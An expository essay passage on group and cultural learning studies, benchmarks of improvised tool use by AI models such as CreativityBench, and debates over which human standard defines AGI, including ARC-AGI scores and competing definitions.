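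This analysis is large enough that the correlations between tasks are unlikely to be a fluke of one sample, but it is weaker evidence about what causes them. Researchers test members' skill separately, whereas they have to observe coordination while the group is working. A group that is doing well may coordinate better because of its success, which would make its working methods look more important than they are. The choice of tasks also matters. A group solving a puzzle that its most able member could solve alone mainly needs to include that person and listen to them, while a ship's navigation team in harbour has to coordinate however clever its plotter is.

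Researchers could get a clearer answer by moving the same people between groups. If c mostly reflects members' ability, a person's groups should do about equally well as long as the partners are equally able. If it depends on how particular people work together, the scores should change a good deal when one set of partners is swapped for another, equally able set. The group score would be useful for predicting what that group will do in either case, but an employer who wanted better teams could use the result to decide whether to look first for abler people or for better combinations of people.

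### From an hour in the laboratory to a society

Unlike researchers who compare Pacific islands, Derex and Boyd could assign students to the two arrangements at random, so they can be fairly sure that the arrangement caused the difference in results.

But these groups lacked much of what people in a society use to learn from each other. In the remedy game, players did not know who was in their group and could not talk or take notes. The computer showed everyone's results accurately and freely, whereas a real craftsman may hide a profitable technique or teach it only to his children. Loyalty also affects whom people learn from. Derex and Boyd cite a study in Fiji in which people were twice as likely to choose someone as a model if that person came from their own village. Such preferences slow the spread of good ideas, but may also preserve the differences that made the partly connected groups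 successful.

The results from these small groups are also hard to scale up. A group of 16 may contain nobody who is very good at a task, but Read and Andersson (2020), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, point out that a society of 500 will have about ten people in the top 2 per cent for any skill. They conclude that hunter-gatherers rarely lack skilled people, and that the complexity of their tools depends on whether the extra work is worthwhile. This is a good reason not to assume that a difference between groups of 2 and 16 would also appear between societies of 500 and 4,000. It is a weaker objection to Henrich's model, in which a hard skill may need improvements that only one learner in a thousand makes, so ten people in the top 2 per cent would not be enough.

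Short experiments also leave little time for learning to become a burden, but people in the 2024 totem chains still spent 20 per cent of their session rebuilding earlier discoveries after one generation, and 35 per cent after three. If that share kept rising, later players would have no time left to discover anything. Societies can postpone this point by giving children years to learn, or by letting one person specialise in bows and another in boats. A chain of strangers with 25 minutes each can't do either, so it may reach its limit much sooner.

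## Tests of improvised tool use in machines

Some AI researchers think improvisation would be a good test of general intelligence in machines, because a machine can't pass it by following steps its builders prepared for that problem. Several have named their tests after MacGyver, the hero of a 1980s American television series who gets out of trouble with whatever is lying around. A machine taking such a test faces roughly the same problem as a child with a pipe cleaner and a tube, except that it usually gets descriptions or pictures instead of real objects.

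### Improvisation as a mark of general intelligence

In 2012 Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato proposed the Piaget-MacGyver Room, named partly after Jean Piaget, a psychologist who studied how children's reasoning develops. The machine's builders learn in advance what is in the room, but not what the machine will have to do there. To count as generally intelligent, the machine must be able to pass any test that someone could construct from the room's contents. A machine with a ready-made routine for bending wire into hooks might get a bucket out of a tube, then fail when the examiner used the same wire for a different problem.

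Vasanth Sarathy and Matthias Scheutz later defined a "MacGyver problem" as one that a machine can't solve with any sequence of the actions whose effects it can already predict. It has to discover something new, such as that the edge of a coin will turn a screw, and then plan again. The same task can therefore be a MacGyver problem for one machine and routine for another, just as bending a wire is tool innovation only for someone who hasn't seen it done.

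The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) includes the Piaget-MacGyver Room among the tests that researchers have proposed for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president said that AGI had arrived, and the society was responding to their statements. The main scores it quotes for Astra are for tasks such as advanced mathematics and computer use. It acknowledges that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

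The most relevant of those scores comes from ARC-AGI-3, in which a system explores unfamiliar interactive environments and works out the goal without written instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. This is evidence that Astra can find things out by exploring, which the Piaget-MacGyver Room also requires, but much weaker evidence about whether it could work out how to use a piece of wire or a coin as a tool.

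### Early comparisons with people

Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik compared how well children, adults and 2023 language models, including GPT-4, could choose an unusual object for a job. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is the object people most associate with drawing, but a teapot would work better because one can trace around its round base. Children and adults usually chose the object that would work. The models were good at identifying which objects belong together, but did worse than people when the solution required ignoring those associations.

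Yufei Tian and colleagues published a larger set of problems, called MacGyver, in 2024. In one, the solver has to get debris from the bottom of a deep pool with a short skimmer, a pool noodle broken in half, leaking goggles and a pair of long tongs. People did well on problems from familiar settings but poorly on those that required specialised knowledge. GPT-4 and other models of that period attempted a wider range of problems, but often proposed physically impossible actions.

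These comparisons are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. Open-ended answers are also hard to score. Many different plans for the pool could work, so someone has to judge each one, and researchers increasingly use another language model to do this.

### A benchmark built from the parts of objects

*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that a computer can score without judging a written plan. The test is based on affordances, the actions that an object's properties make possible. A door key, for example, can cut the tape on a box because it has a hard, jagged edge. The affordance belongs to that edge rather than to the whole key, so a model has to name both the right object and the right part.

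Qian and colleagues first had GPT-5.2 describe household objects from eight settings, including kitchens, garages and gardens. For each part of an object, the model recorded physical properties such as shape, material and rigidity, and temporary states such as whether the part was wet, hidden or full. These states can change what an object is good for. For example, a vacuum-cleaner bag can hold things when it is empty but might serve as a cushion when it is full.

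GPT-5.2 then listed each part's normal use and five improvised uses, graded from 1 (a last resort) to 5 (something people would readily do). Each use came with its conditions, such as having to break a glass lens before cutting with it. The resulting collection has 3,816 objects and about 157,000 uses, but a wet sponge and a dry one count as separate objects. Qian and colleagues sampled 50 objects for each setting, so there are at most about 400 different kinds of object.

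Qian and colleagues made the problems by working backwards from a use. If the use was applying a little moisture to a surface, the problem might be about someone who wants to treat a small stain on a jacket but has no spray bottle or wet cloth. GPT-5.2 wrote the problem without mentioning the intended object. It also compared the intended answer with the other parts and objects in the scene by how easy, safe and normal each would be to use. If another part of the intended object was better or about as good, the researchers chose a new answer. They left out other objects that were better or too close to call, then added between 3 and 12 objects that were meant to be worse choices. This produced about 14,000 problems.

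In the main test, a model receives the problem along with every object, its parts and their recorded properties. It must name one object and one part and explain how to use it. The answer is fully correct only if both names match the answer key. A second score measures how often the object alone is right.

The table gives these scores for ten models and for ten people with backgrounds in science or technology who tried 100 of the problems. The last two columns give another model's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how workable the proposed uses were. That model was Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

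| | Right object (%) | Right object and part (%) | Workability when both were right | Workability when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1 | 18.2 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 48.6 | 16.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 57.2 | 11.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 35.5 | 16.7 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 36.9 | 15.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5 | 25.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 24.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
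| Qwen3-4B | 52.8 | 18.8 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3 | 21.5 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 52.6 | 20.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| People | 45.0 | 14.6 | – | – |

These scores are low but well above chance. A scene contains between 4 and 13 objects with about seven parts each, so choosing at random would give the right object about 14 per cent of the time and both the right object and the right part about 2 per cent of the time. When models found the right object, they also chose the right part 37 per cent of the time on average.

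Qian and colleagues conclude that models can often tell which object might help, but not which part of it would help or why. They also think that general reasoning ability doesn't guarantee creative tool use, since Qwen3-32B matched the answer key more often than GPT-5.2 did. Making a model larger helped up to a point. Qwen3-14B did much better than Qwen3-4B, but Qwen3-32B did only slightly better than Qwen3-14B.

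Telling models to reason through each object's properties step by step made little difference, but scores fell sharply when models had to ask for information. In a sample of about 1,400 problems, models first saw only the objects' names and had to request each description. GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2 to 8.3 per cent, and Qwen3-32B's from 24.9 to 7.0 per cent. GPT-5.2 took fewer than three turns on average before answering. When it got both the object and the part wrong, it had looked at the right object only 8 per cent of the time.

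### Are the wrong answers really wrong?

The last two columns of the table suggest that the five GPT and Gemini models may have scored low partly because they often found reasonable solutions that differed from the answer key. Their average workability was 3.9 out of 5 both when they matched the key and when they chose a completely different object and part. This explanation fits the other five models less well, because their average fell from 3.3 to 2.3. The workability scores also weaken the conclusion that Qwen3-32B is better than GPT-5.2 at creative tool use, because Qwen matched the key more often but proposed less workable uses when it didn't.

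The judge did not test any of the solutions, and may have favoured some because their instructions were confident and well written. When it was also given prepared reasons for preferring the official answer, it chose that answer over 95 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence for the official answer, because the reasons came from the same process that had selected it. A fairer check would give people both solutions, without saying which was official, and the objects to try them on.

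GPT-5.2's own score is another reason to doubt that the answer key always gives the best answer. The model wrote both the problems and the answers, but matched its own answers only 18 per cent of the time when it tried to solve the problems afresh. This is probably partly because it is easier to invent a problem for a given use than to find a use that solves a given problem. But some of the problems may also have several good answers.

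After answering, the people who took the test saw the official solution and the reasons for it, and rated its persuasiveness at 3.58 out of 5 on average. They too evidently thought most of the official solutions were sensible, but they could still have had sensible solutions of their own.

### From descriptions to pictures

A later version, MM-CreativityBench, has models look for the solution in pictures. In *Advancing Creative Physical Intelligence in Large Multimodal Models*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) generated an image of each scene, a closer image of each object and a close-up of each part. A model starts with the whole scene. At each step, it can look more closely at an object or part, or give its final answer. The benchmark has 333 test problems.

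In one problem, damp hair and soap have blocked the narrow overflow slot of a bathroom sink, and someone wants to loosen the blockage enough to rinse it away. The available objects include a double-edged razor and an electric beard trimmer with an adjustable guard. The official answer is the guard's comb, whose stiff plastic teeth are thin enough to fit in the slot and pull at the hair.

Qwen3-VL-4B's reasoning started with the trimmer's cutting head, but its final answer was the razor's blade, which scored zero because both the object and the part were wrong. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, answered with the trimmer's cutting head, which counted as the right object but the wrong part. Both answers seem to reflect an assumption that clearing a slot requires something sharp, although the blockage was soft and a blade could cut the user.

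After further training, the smaller model also looked at the razor first, but then it moved on to the trimmer, requested a close-up of the guard's comb and identified the exposed teeth. It answered that the user could wiggle the comb in the slot to rake out the hair, and received credit for both the object and the part.

The official answer is easy to defend in that case but harder to defend in another, where a metal towel hook is pressing into a painted wall and the user wants a small protector to prevent a dent. The untrained 8B model suggested a soft towel. The official answer is the rubber pad on the end of a shower-curtain rod, which Qian and colleagues prefer because a towel might bunch up or slip. Many people would still choose the towel, if only because the pad helps hold up the shower curtain.

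The next table shows the results for eight models as their developers released them, and for two small Qwen models before and after the extra training. It also shows how many different objects and parts each model examined before answering.

| | Right object (%) | Right object and part (%) | Objects inspected | Parts inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43.5 | 19.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | 18.3 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
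| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.7 | 24.0 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.1 | 19.2 | 5.0 | 3.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 42.6 | 15.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 34.5 | 15.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 35.4 | 16.5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 40.2 | 18.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.3 | 15.6 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 58.3 | 41.7 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained | 58.3 | 39.3 | 4.1 | 2.3 |

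With only 333 problems, a score near 20 per cent could easily be four points too high or too low, so most of the untrained models are too close to rank. Looking at more objects was not enough to do well, since Qwen3-VL-8B inspected about three times as many as GPT-5.4 and got the same score.

The newest OpenAI models tested were GPT-5.2 on the text version and GPT-5.4 on the picture version. Both are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the scores don't measure what the best current systems can do.

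### What the training taught

The effect of training is much larger than the differences between untrained models. The two small models were trained on 868 other problems. They first imitated worked examples of checking promising objects and parts in turn. They then learned to prefer responses based on what the pictures showed over fluent ones that, for instance, claimed properties an object didn't have. The 4B model's score rose from 15.6 to 41.7 per cent, and its average number of turns fell from about 19 to 6.

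This is a form of social learning, since the worked examples came from outside the model and drew on recorded knowledge about the objects. But none of the objects in the training problems appeared in the test, so the trained models weren't simply repeating solutions. They transferred their training well compared with the children who couldn't remake their hook with wooden rods.

It is less clear what carried over from practice to the test. Both drew on the same collection of uses and the same idea of a good answer. The models may have learned to examine objects more carefully, or they may have learned what sort of answer tends to score well. The large fall in the number of turns fits either explanation. Researchers could distinguish between them by giving the trained models problems written by other people, with solutions that someone had physically tested.

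### Improvisation or recall?

IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that tests can overestimate or underestimate the intelligence of people, animals and machines. A test-taker may look clever by using a shortcut, like the horse Clever Hans, which seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unspoken cues. Others may do badly because the procedure is unfamiliar or the materials are hard to perceive.

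The most likely shortcut for a language model is to repeat an answer it has read. Psychologists have described the bucket-and-wire problem and Duncker's candle problem in many publications, so a model that suggests bending the wire or pinning up the box may be repeating a published solution. Household tips also contain thousands of improvised uses, such as cutting tape with a key. Researchers can't easily tell which of these a model has seen, because developers train it on a large share of everything people have written.

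CreativityBench reduces the problem by using newly written scenes and requiring a particular part, but can't eliminate it. Models did better when the intended use was common in the collection or came naturally to people. People's scores depended less on how common or natural the use was. This would be expected if models rely on uses they have often read about and people rely more on working out what an object could do.

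The pattern may also have another cause. People would avoid a use graded as a last resort if they had a choice, so a model may have good reason to choose something else. In the picture version, models did no better when the intended use was natural. Qian and colleagues suggest that more of the objects in a scene share natural uses, which makes the official answer harder to pick out. Together, the two results don't show how much the models were recalling.

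GPT-5.4's choices of what to look at are more direct evidence that it relied on prior knowledge. In 58 per cent of the problems it got fully right, it had not asked for a close-up of the part it named, so it must have used the picture of the whole scene, a closer picture of the object, or what it already knew about such objects. But people also rely on prior knowledge. Someone who needs to scrape ice off a windscreen knows without inspecting a bank card that its edge is thin and stiff.

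Recall is not a reason to dismiss a machine's answer, but a machine that can only recall will fail when no one has written about anything similar. One way to test whether a machine can do more would be to describe invented materials with unusual properties, such as a cloth that goes rigid when wet, and set problems that depend on those properties. The solutions could not have been in the model's training data, although the model could still use general information about rigid things.

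### Did people and machines face the same problem?

The people in the CreativityBench study also worked from written descriptions, without the objects or pictures of them. Qian and colleagues attribute the participants' low scores mainly to the effort of keeping track of so much text. The largest scenes have about 90 parts, each with roughly 16 recorded properties. A model receives all of this at once and doesn't get tired or bored. A person in the room would see most of it at a glance and could pick up the comb to check whether it was stiff.

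The comparison is fair in that people and models were given the same written problem, but it doesn't measure how well people improvise. The people's score of 14.6 per cent is below the average of the ten models, which doesn't show that these models are better than people at finding tools in a kitchen or garage. Choosing a suitable human comparison is a broader question, because a different format, more time or more practice could raise the human score without changing anyone's ability.

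Written problems also remove some of the work of inventing a tool. The model receives a list of objects already divided into parts and chooses from these fixed options, which is closer to choosing a ready-made hook than to thinking of one. Models' scores fell sharply when they had to request each description, but even then somebody had already decided which objects and parts might matter.

Neither benchmark requires the machine to carry out its plan. The person at the tube might bend the wire too far, find that the hook doesn't fit and try again, having learned something that wasn't in any description. Sarathy and Scheutz's definition allows for such discoveries, because a machine may have to act to learn what its materials can do. A robot might see the solution but be unable to grip the wire, so a physical test would need to record where each attempt went wrong.

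### What a failure shows

Most young children fail to think of the hook, so a machine's failure to think of it doesn't show that the machine lacks something every human has. The failure might show that the machine is worse than adults, but only if the adults had the same information and a comparable chance to explore.

Researchers could learn more from a failure if they then showed the machine a solution and let it try again, as psychologists do with children. A machine that succeeded after the demonstration would resemble a child who can manufacture a tool but not yet innovate one, while a machine that still couldn't make or choose a hook would have trouble using what others know. The training experiment with the small Qwen models partly does this, but it used hundreds of problems rather than a single demonstration.

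The trial should also introduce new materials after the demonstration, because copying a wire hook takes less understanding than making one from something else. If researchers gave people and machines a single demonstration and then the same unfamiliar materials, they could compare how much each learned from the demonstration and how much each could add.

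## Which humans count as the standard for human-level AI

Whether a machine has reached human level depends on which humans it is compared with. These might be typical people, educated adults, leading experts, a panel in which only some members need to succeed, or everyone alive working together. The same answers can meet one of these standards and fall short of another.

Definitions of AGI often don't specify which humans a machine should be compared with. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, gives the example of a machine that is better than the average human at cognitive tasks, which leaves open which humans, which tasks, and how much time and help they get. Aguilera Briones also checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, the paper reached different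 verdicts on the same systems depending on the definition. Definitions based on how well a system performs tasks supported the claim, but those based on a profile of mental abilities, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, did not. Economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. One person chose and scored the definitions, so someone else might get different results, and newer systems might change some of them.

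### The typical person

In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared machines with typical people. They rebuilt 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the online shop Steam, then recruited 106 people online, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. They set the median human score on each game to 100. Seven models, the newest from late 2025, played all the games, which paused every second while the model chose its next moves. The best model scored 8.5 overall.

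Part of the gap comes from how Ying and colleagues combined the 100 scores. They counted any score below 1 as 1, then took the geometric mean, which is the hundredth root of the scores' product. Suppose a model scores 30 on 65 of the games and 0 on the other 35. Its geometric mean is about 9, while its ordinary average is about 20. The typical player is far ahead by either measure, but someone who saw only the geometric mean might not realize that the model had made progress on most of the games.

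The choice of games also favours people. Designers made them for people to enjoy, and the researchers kept only games with high ratings and at least 10,000 reviews. Someone who has never seen a game probably still expects coins to be worth collecting and spikes to be dangerous. The median player has therefore already learned a good deal from games other people made.

### The well-educated adult

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) set a more demanding standard. They count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their test divides thinking into ten abilities, following the theory behind most modern intelligence tests. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The table shows their scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

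| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Both models did best on knowledge that takes people years of schooling, and neither could store new long-term memories, which people do without trying.

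The term "well-educated adult" is less clear. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want a standard for individuals, not one that pools what all educated people know. But their sample questions cover the shape of a sulfur tetrafluoride molecule, the aims of the Congress of Vienna, the role of Iran's Guardian Council and a calculus problem. Few graduates could answer all of these. They acknowledge that a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every area they test, rather than just anyone with a college degree.

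They also acknowledge that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. The officers who died on King William Island would probably have scored higher than the Netsilik on the general knowledge questions.

A single total can hide a serious weakness. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes ways of combining the scores that penalise an uneven profile, because a person with an extreme deficit in one ability usually has trouble functioning. With a geometric mean, GPT-5's zero for storing memories would reduce its total from 57 to zero. That seems too harsh, since people with severe amnesia can often still reason and hold a conversation. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, an article on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, David Duffy similarly compares language models to patients with neurological deficits such as memory loss, and doesn't think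 such deficits mean that someone lacks general intelligence. If he is right, some generally intelligent people could not meet the standard for AGI.

### Experts, alone and in groups

The AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested in 2023 that people should specify how many experts an AI is being compared with and how much time those experts have. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at tasks they can do at a glance, such as recognising an object, and a one-month AGI at tasks such as supervising a large project. Ngo also uses a second variable, n, for the number of experts working together. If n is eight billion and t is one year, the standard is what all of humanity could do together in a year.

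Under Ngo's scheme, a system can be at expert level for an hour's work but not for a month's. However, the number of experts (n) and the time they have (t) don't alone determine how well a group will do. In Derex and Boyd's remedy game, for example, groups of six did better if they started in pairs. Someone using the scheme would also have to specify how the experts may share their work.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current systems already have general intelligence. They define this informally as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They look for evidence at three levels, as Erika Johnson explains for the University of California. The first level is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, such as winning gold medals in olympiads, solving PhD-level problems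 in several fields, and reasoning competently about creative and practical matters. The third is making revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which very few people ever do. They conclude that the best language models have reached the first two levels, and that general intelligence does not require the third.

This is a reasonable objection to anyone who demands more of machines than of people. No individual could pass a test that required original work in every science. But the second level also asks for more than most people can do, so a machine that passes it may look superhuman while still failing at things most people find easy. For example, typical players did far better than the best models at unfamiliar games, and most of those players presumably could not have won an olympiad medal. Because the definition includes the word "almost", two people could agree on everything a system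 can and can't do, yet disagree about whether the things it can't do are few or minor enough to ignore.

Several philosophers objected in the comments on Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but accuse critics of bias towards humans for saying that AGI needs a body. Some of the cognitive tasks people perform involve controlling movement, so a system that can't control movement lacks some of the abilities the definition is based on. The definition allows this gap only if controlling movement is a small enough part of what people do.

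Tim Maudlin's objection applies whichever humans one chooses as the standard, because it concerns where a machine's answers come from. He argues that a large enough table of questions and answers could pass any test conducted by keyboard without being intelligent. When we judge a person's answer, we rely on knowing roughly how people produce answers, and we would think less of a good answer if the person had looked it up on a phone. Maudlin thinks we should use the same kind of background knowledge when we judge a machine.

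*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from discussing general intelligence to discussing AGI. Many readers would expect a machine with AGI to be able to do most jobs, but a person can be generally intelligent without that ability.

### When an average and a panel disagree

Panels have become a common source of human scores for difficult benchmarks, partly because they show that the tasks are possible. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The organisation ARC Prize tested the puzzles on more than 400 people. They scored 60 per cent on average, but each puzzle was solved by at least two of them. A machine that scored 80 per cent would therefore beat the average tester by 20 percentage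 points but still fall short of the panel's combined score of 100 per cent.

The two human results are compatible because the panel gets many chances at each task, so its perfect score doesn't mean that anyone on it could get one. Suppose nine people try a task and each has a 60 per cent chance of solving it, independently of the others. The chance that all nine fail is 0.4^9, or about 0.03 per cent. The chance that exactly one succeeds is 9 × 0.6 × 0.4^8, or about 0.35 per cent. At least two therefore succeed about 99.6 per cent of the time. But each person would solve ten such tasks in a row only about once in 165 tries.

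Real tasks don't fit this calculation because some are harder than others, so if one person fails a task, the next person is more likely to fail it too. The table shows three sets of tasks on which the average tester would score 60 per cent.

| Chance that one tester solves a task | Share of tasks that at least two of nine solve |
|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 99.6% |
| 95% on half the tasks, 25% on the other half | 85% |
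| 100% on three-fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 60% |

The real panel scored 100 per cent, higher than the predictions in the second and third rows, partly because ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people had solved.

People also differ in ability. If 60 per cent of testers could solve every task and the others none, the average would still be 60 per cent, but many individuals would match the panel. Telling these possibilities apart requires knowing who solved which tasks. Similarly, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) point out in *On the Measure of a Model* that two AI systems can have the same average even though one fails only the hardest tasks and the other fails some of the easiest. They recommend measuring how success changes as tasks get harder.

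The research organisation Epoch AI obtained similarly mixed results in 2025 with FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. It gave 23 of the problems to eight teams of mathematics students and specialists, who had four and a half hours and could use the internet. The average team solved 19 per cent of the problems, and the teams combined solved 35 per cent, counting a problem as solved if at least one team solved it. OpenAI's model o4-mini scored 22 per cent, more than the average team but less than the teams combined.

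The combined score gives people eight attempts at each problem. A fairer comparison would also run the model eight times and count a problem as solved if any run succeeded. The model might gain less from this than people do, because the specialists on different teams know different mathematics, while eight runs of one model start with the same knowledge.

The choice between these standards now matters much less on FrontierMath. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the benchmark's hardest tier. Epoch's teams attempted different problems, but it is hard to believe that any team would have done as well in an afternoon.

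ARC-AGI-3 also takes into account how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. However, a machine can beat the median even when some people do better. For example, if five people finish a level in 10, 14, 20, 32 and 60 actions, a machine that finishes it in 16 beats the median of 20 but uses more actions than two of the five people.

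Astra's score depended even more on the software around it, rising from 62.7 per cent with the standard software to 99.9 per cent with the adapter that preserved its reasoning. People remember their earlier thinking as they play a game, so the adapter may be closer to their situation. The standard software doesn't depend on which company made the model, so it is better for ranking models against each other. There could therefore be a good reason to quote one score when comparing Astra with people and the other when comparing it with rival models. ARC Prize itself warns that mastering the whole benchmark would not prove that a system is AGI.

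The AGI Society also warns against judging one machine by what several have done. If a company shows that one of its systems can do advanced mathematics and another can control a robot, it hasn't shown that either system can do both. Crediting one system with both results would be like crediting one human tester with the score of a whole panel.

### Puzzles meant to need no schooling

François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, wanted its puzzles to be fair to both people and machines. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. On this view, a system deserves less credit for a skill if its builders gave it the answer or a huge amount of practice.

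ARC tasks are therefore supposed to rely only on "core knowledge", which psychologists think children are born with or develop very early. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and continue to exist and that some things pursue goals, as well as the ability to count small numbers and compare simple shapes. Solvers don't need language or facts learned at school.

Chen and colleagues don't think learning efficiency matters so much. Critics say that language models need far more text than children do to learn a language. Chen and colleagues reply that someone who took ten years to become a chess master is just as good a player as someone who took a year. That is true of chess, but if both players took up an unfamiliar game, most people would bet on the one who had learned chess in a year.

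Designers of intelligence tests tried to remove the influence of culture long before ARC. In Raven's Progressive Matrices, which date from the 1930s, people see a pattern of shapes with one piece missing and choose the piece that completes it. Many psychologists thought such puzzles depended less on education than vocabulary or arithmetic tests did. That would suggest that scores stay fairly steady from one generation to the next.

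Scores on IQ tests have risen quickly. In 1987 the political scientist James Flynn reported that young Dutch men called up for military service had gained about 20 IQ points between 1952 and 1982 on a test based on Raven's puzzles. IQ tests usually have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so a man with an average score in 1952 would have been in roughly the bottom tenth by 1982. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined data from 31 countries and found that scores on tests of fluid ability, which are supposed to depend least on what people have learned, had risen by about 0.41 points a year, compared with 0.21 for crystallised ability.

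Genes can't have changed that much in 30 years, so something about people's lives must have. Flynn thought that schooling and modern work had taught people to sort things into abstract categories and to take hypothetical questions seriously. Better food and health may also have contributed, so the rise may not all be evidence of cultural learning. But all of these explanations imply that the circumstances people grew up in can affect how hard they find a puzzle, even one that requires no particular facts.

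This makes it doubtful that ARC's human scores depend on core knowledge alone. Someone may know that objects hold together but have no practice at finding rules in coloured grids. The 60 per cent score on ARC-AGI-2 comes from a sample of people in the 2020s, who had probably seen many diagrams, puzzles and video games. People without that experience might do worse or just as well. Researchers could find out by giving the tasks to adults who have had little schooling and seldom use screens.

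Dhar and colleagues question whether tests like ARC are useful for judging machines. In their comparison of language models, people did not reliably prefer the answers of models with higher ARC scores. Dhar and colleagues would measure average performance over a broad range of tasks instead of intelligence. But someone still has to choose those tasks and decide how much each one counts. A list of what office workers do would give a different result from a list of what hunters do.

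### Should people and machines keep their tools?

Chollet tried to test people and machines with as little inherited knowledge as possible. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues instead for measuring people and models together with their tools. Developers now give language models search engines and programs that run code, so Krakauer thinks testing a model without them is like measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. He points out that most of what makes human thinking distinctive, including writing, mathematics and science, appeared after the brain had stopped evolving in any substantial way.

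Hendrycks and colleagues take nearly the opposite position. They call the use of external search a "capability contortion", in which a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. A model that looks up facts may seem to have a good memory even though it can't reliably recall what it learned in training. It may also have no memory of the previous day's interactions, which a web search can't supply. They make the same criticism when a model rereads a long record of earlier work because it can't store new memories.

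Each position suits a different purpose. An employer who wants to know whether a system can do a job should test it with the tools it would have at work. A researcher who wants to know why it fails, or what would happen if the tools broke down, should also test it without them. The researcher doesn't have to decide whether a tool is part of its user's mind, as Clark and Chalmers argue Otto's notebook is.

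People and AI models should have similar help when they are compared. Epoch's mathematics teams could use the internet, so it would have made little sense to compare them with a model that couldn't. Likewise, a person who has to answer from memory is a poor comparison for a model that can search the web.

Similar help is becoming harder to define. Krakauer notes that the tools now include language models. If people taking the test could use everything they normally work with, many would ask a model, and the test would compare a model with a person using one. If they had to work without it, they would resemble the literate person who isn't allowed to write. A developer could report both human scores, but the gap between them would probably change with every new model.

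### Are people general?

Each of these standards treats human intelligence as general. Judah Goldfeder, Yann LeCun and colleagues dispute this in a 2026 paper. They argue that people are specialised for the things that mattered to their survival, and seem general mainly because they rarely notice what they can't do. A person can instantly recognise a friend in a crowd but struggles to multiply two six-digit numbers. Goldfeder and colleagues think AI developers should stop aiming for human-like generality and build specialised systems that can learn to outperform people at any important task.

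In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying and colleagues want to sample from all the games that people could design for each other. This range is broad, but it includes only games that some people can learn and enjoy. A machine could be much better than people at countless other tasks and get no credit for them. A test like this can show whether a machine is versatile in the way people are, but not whether people are versatile compared with everything else that could exist.

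Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had answered a similar claim by LeCun in December 2025. He said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Nobody with limited time and memory can be equally good at everything, he argued, but human brains can in principle learn an enormous range of things. His examples were chess, science and jet airliners, which people invented with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

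This is a good answer to the claim that people are narrow specialists, but being able to do something in principle is a very weak requirement. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, points out that a universal computer can carry out any procedure that another computer can, but often much more slowly. If intelligence includes acting well in the time available, the slower computer could be much less intelligent. A person with unlimited time and paper could work out by hand everything a language model computes, but that doesn't show how well they would answer a question today.

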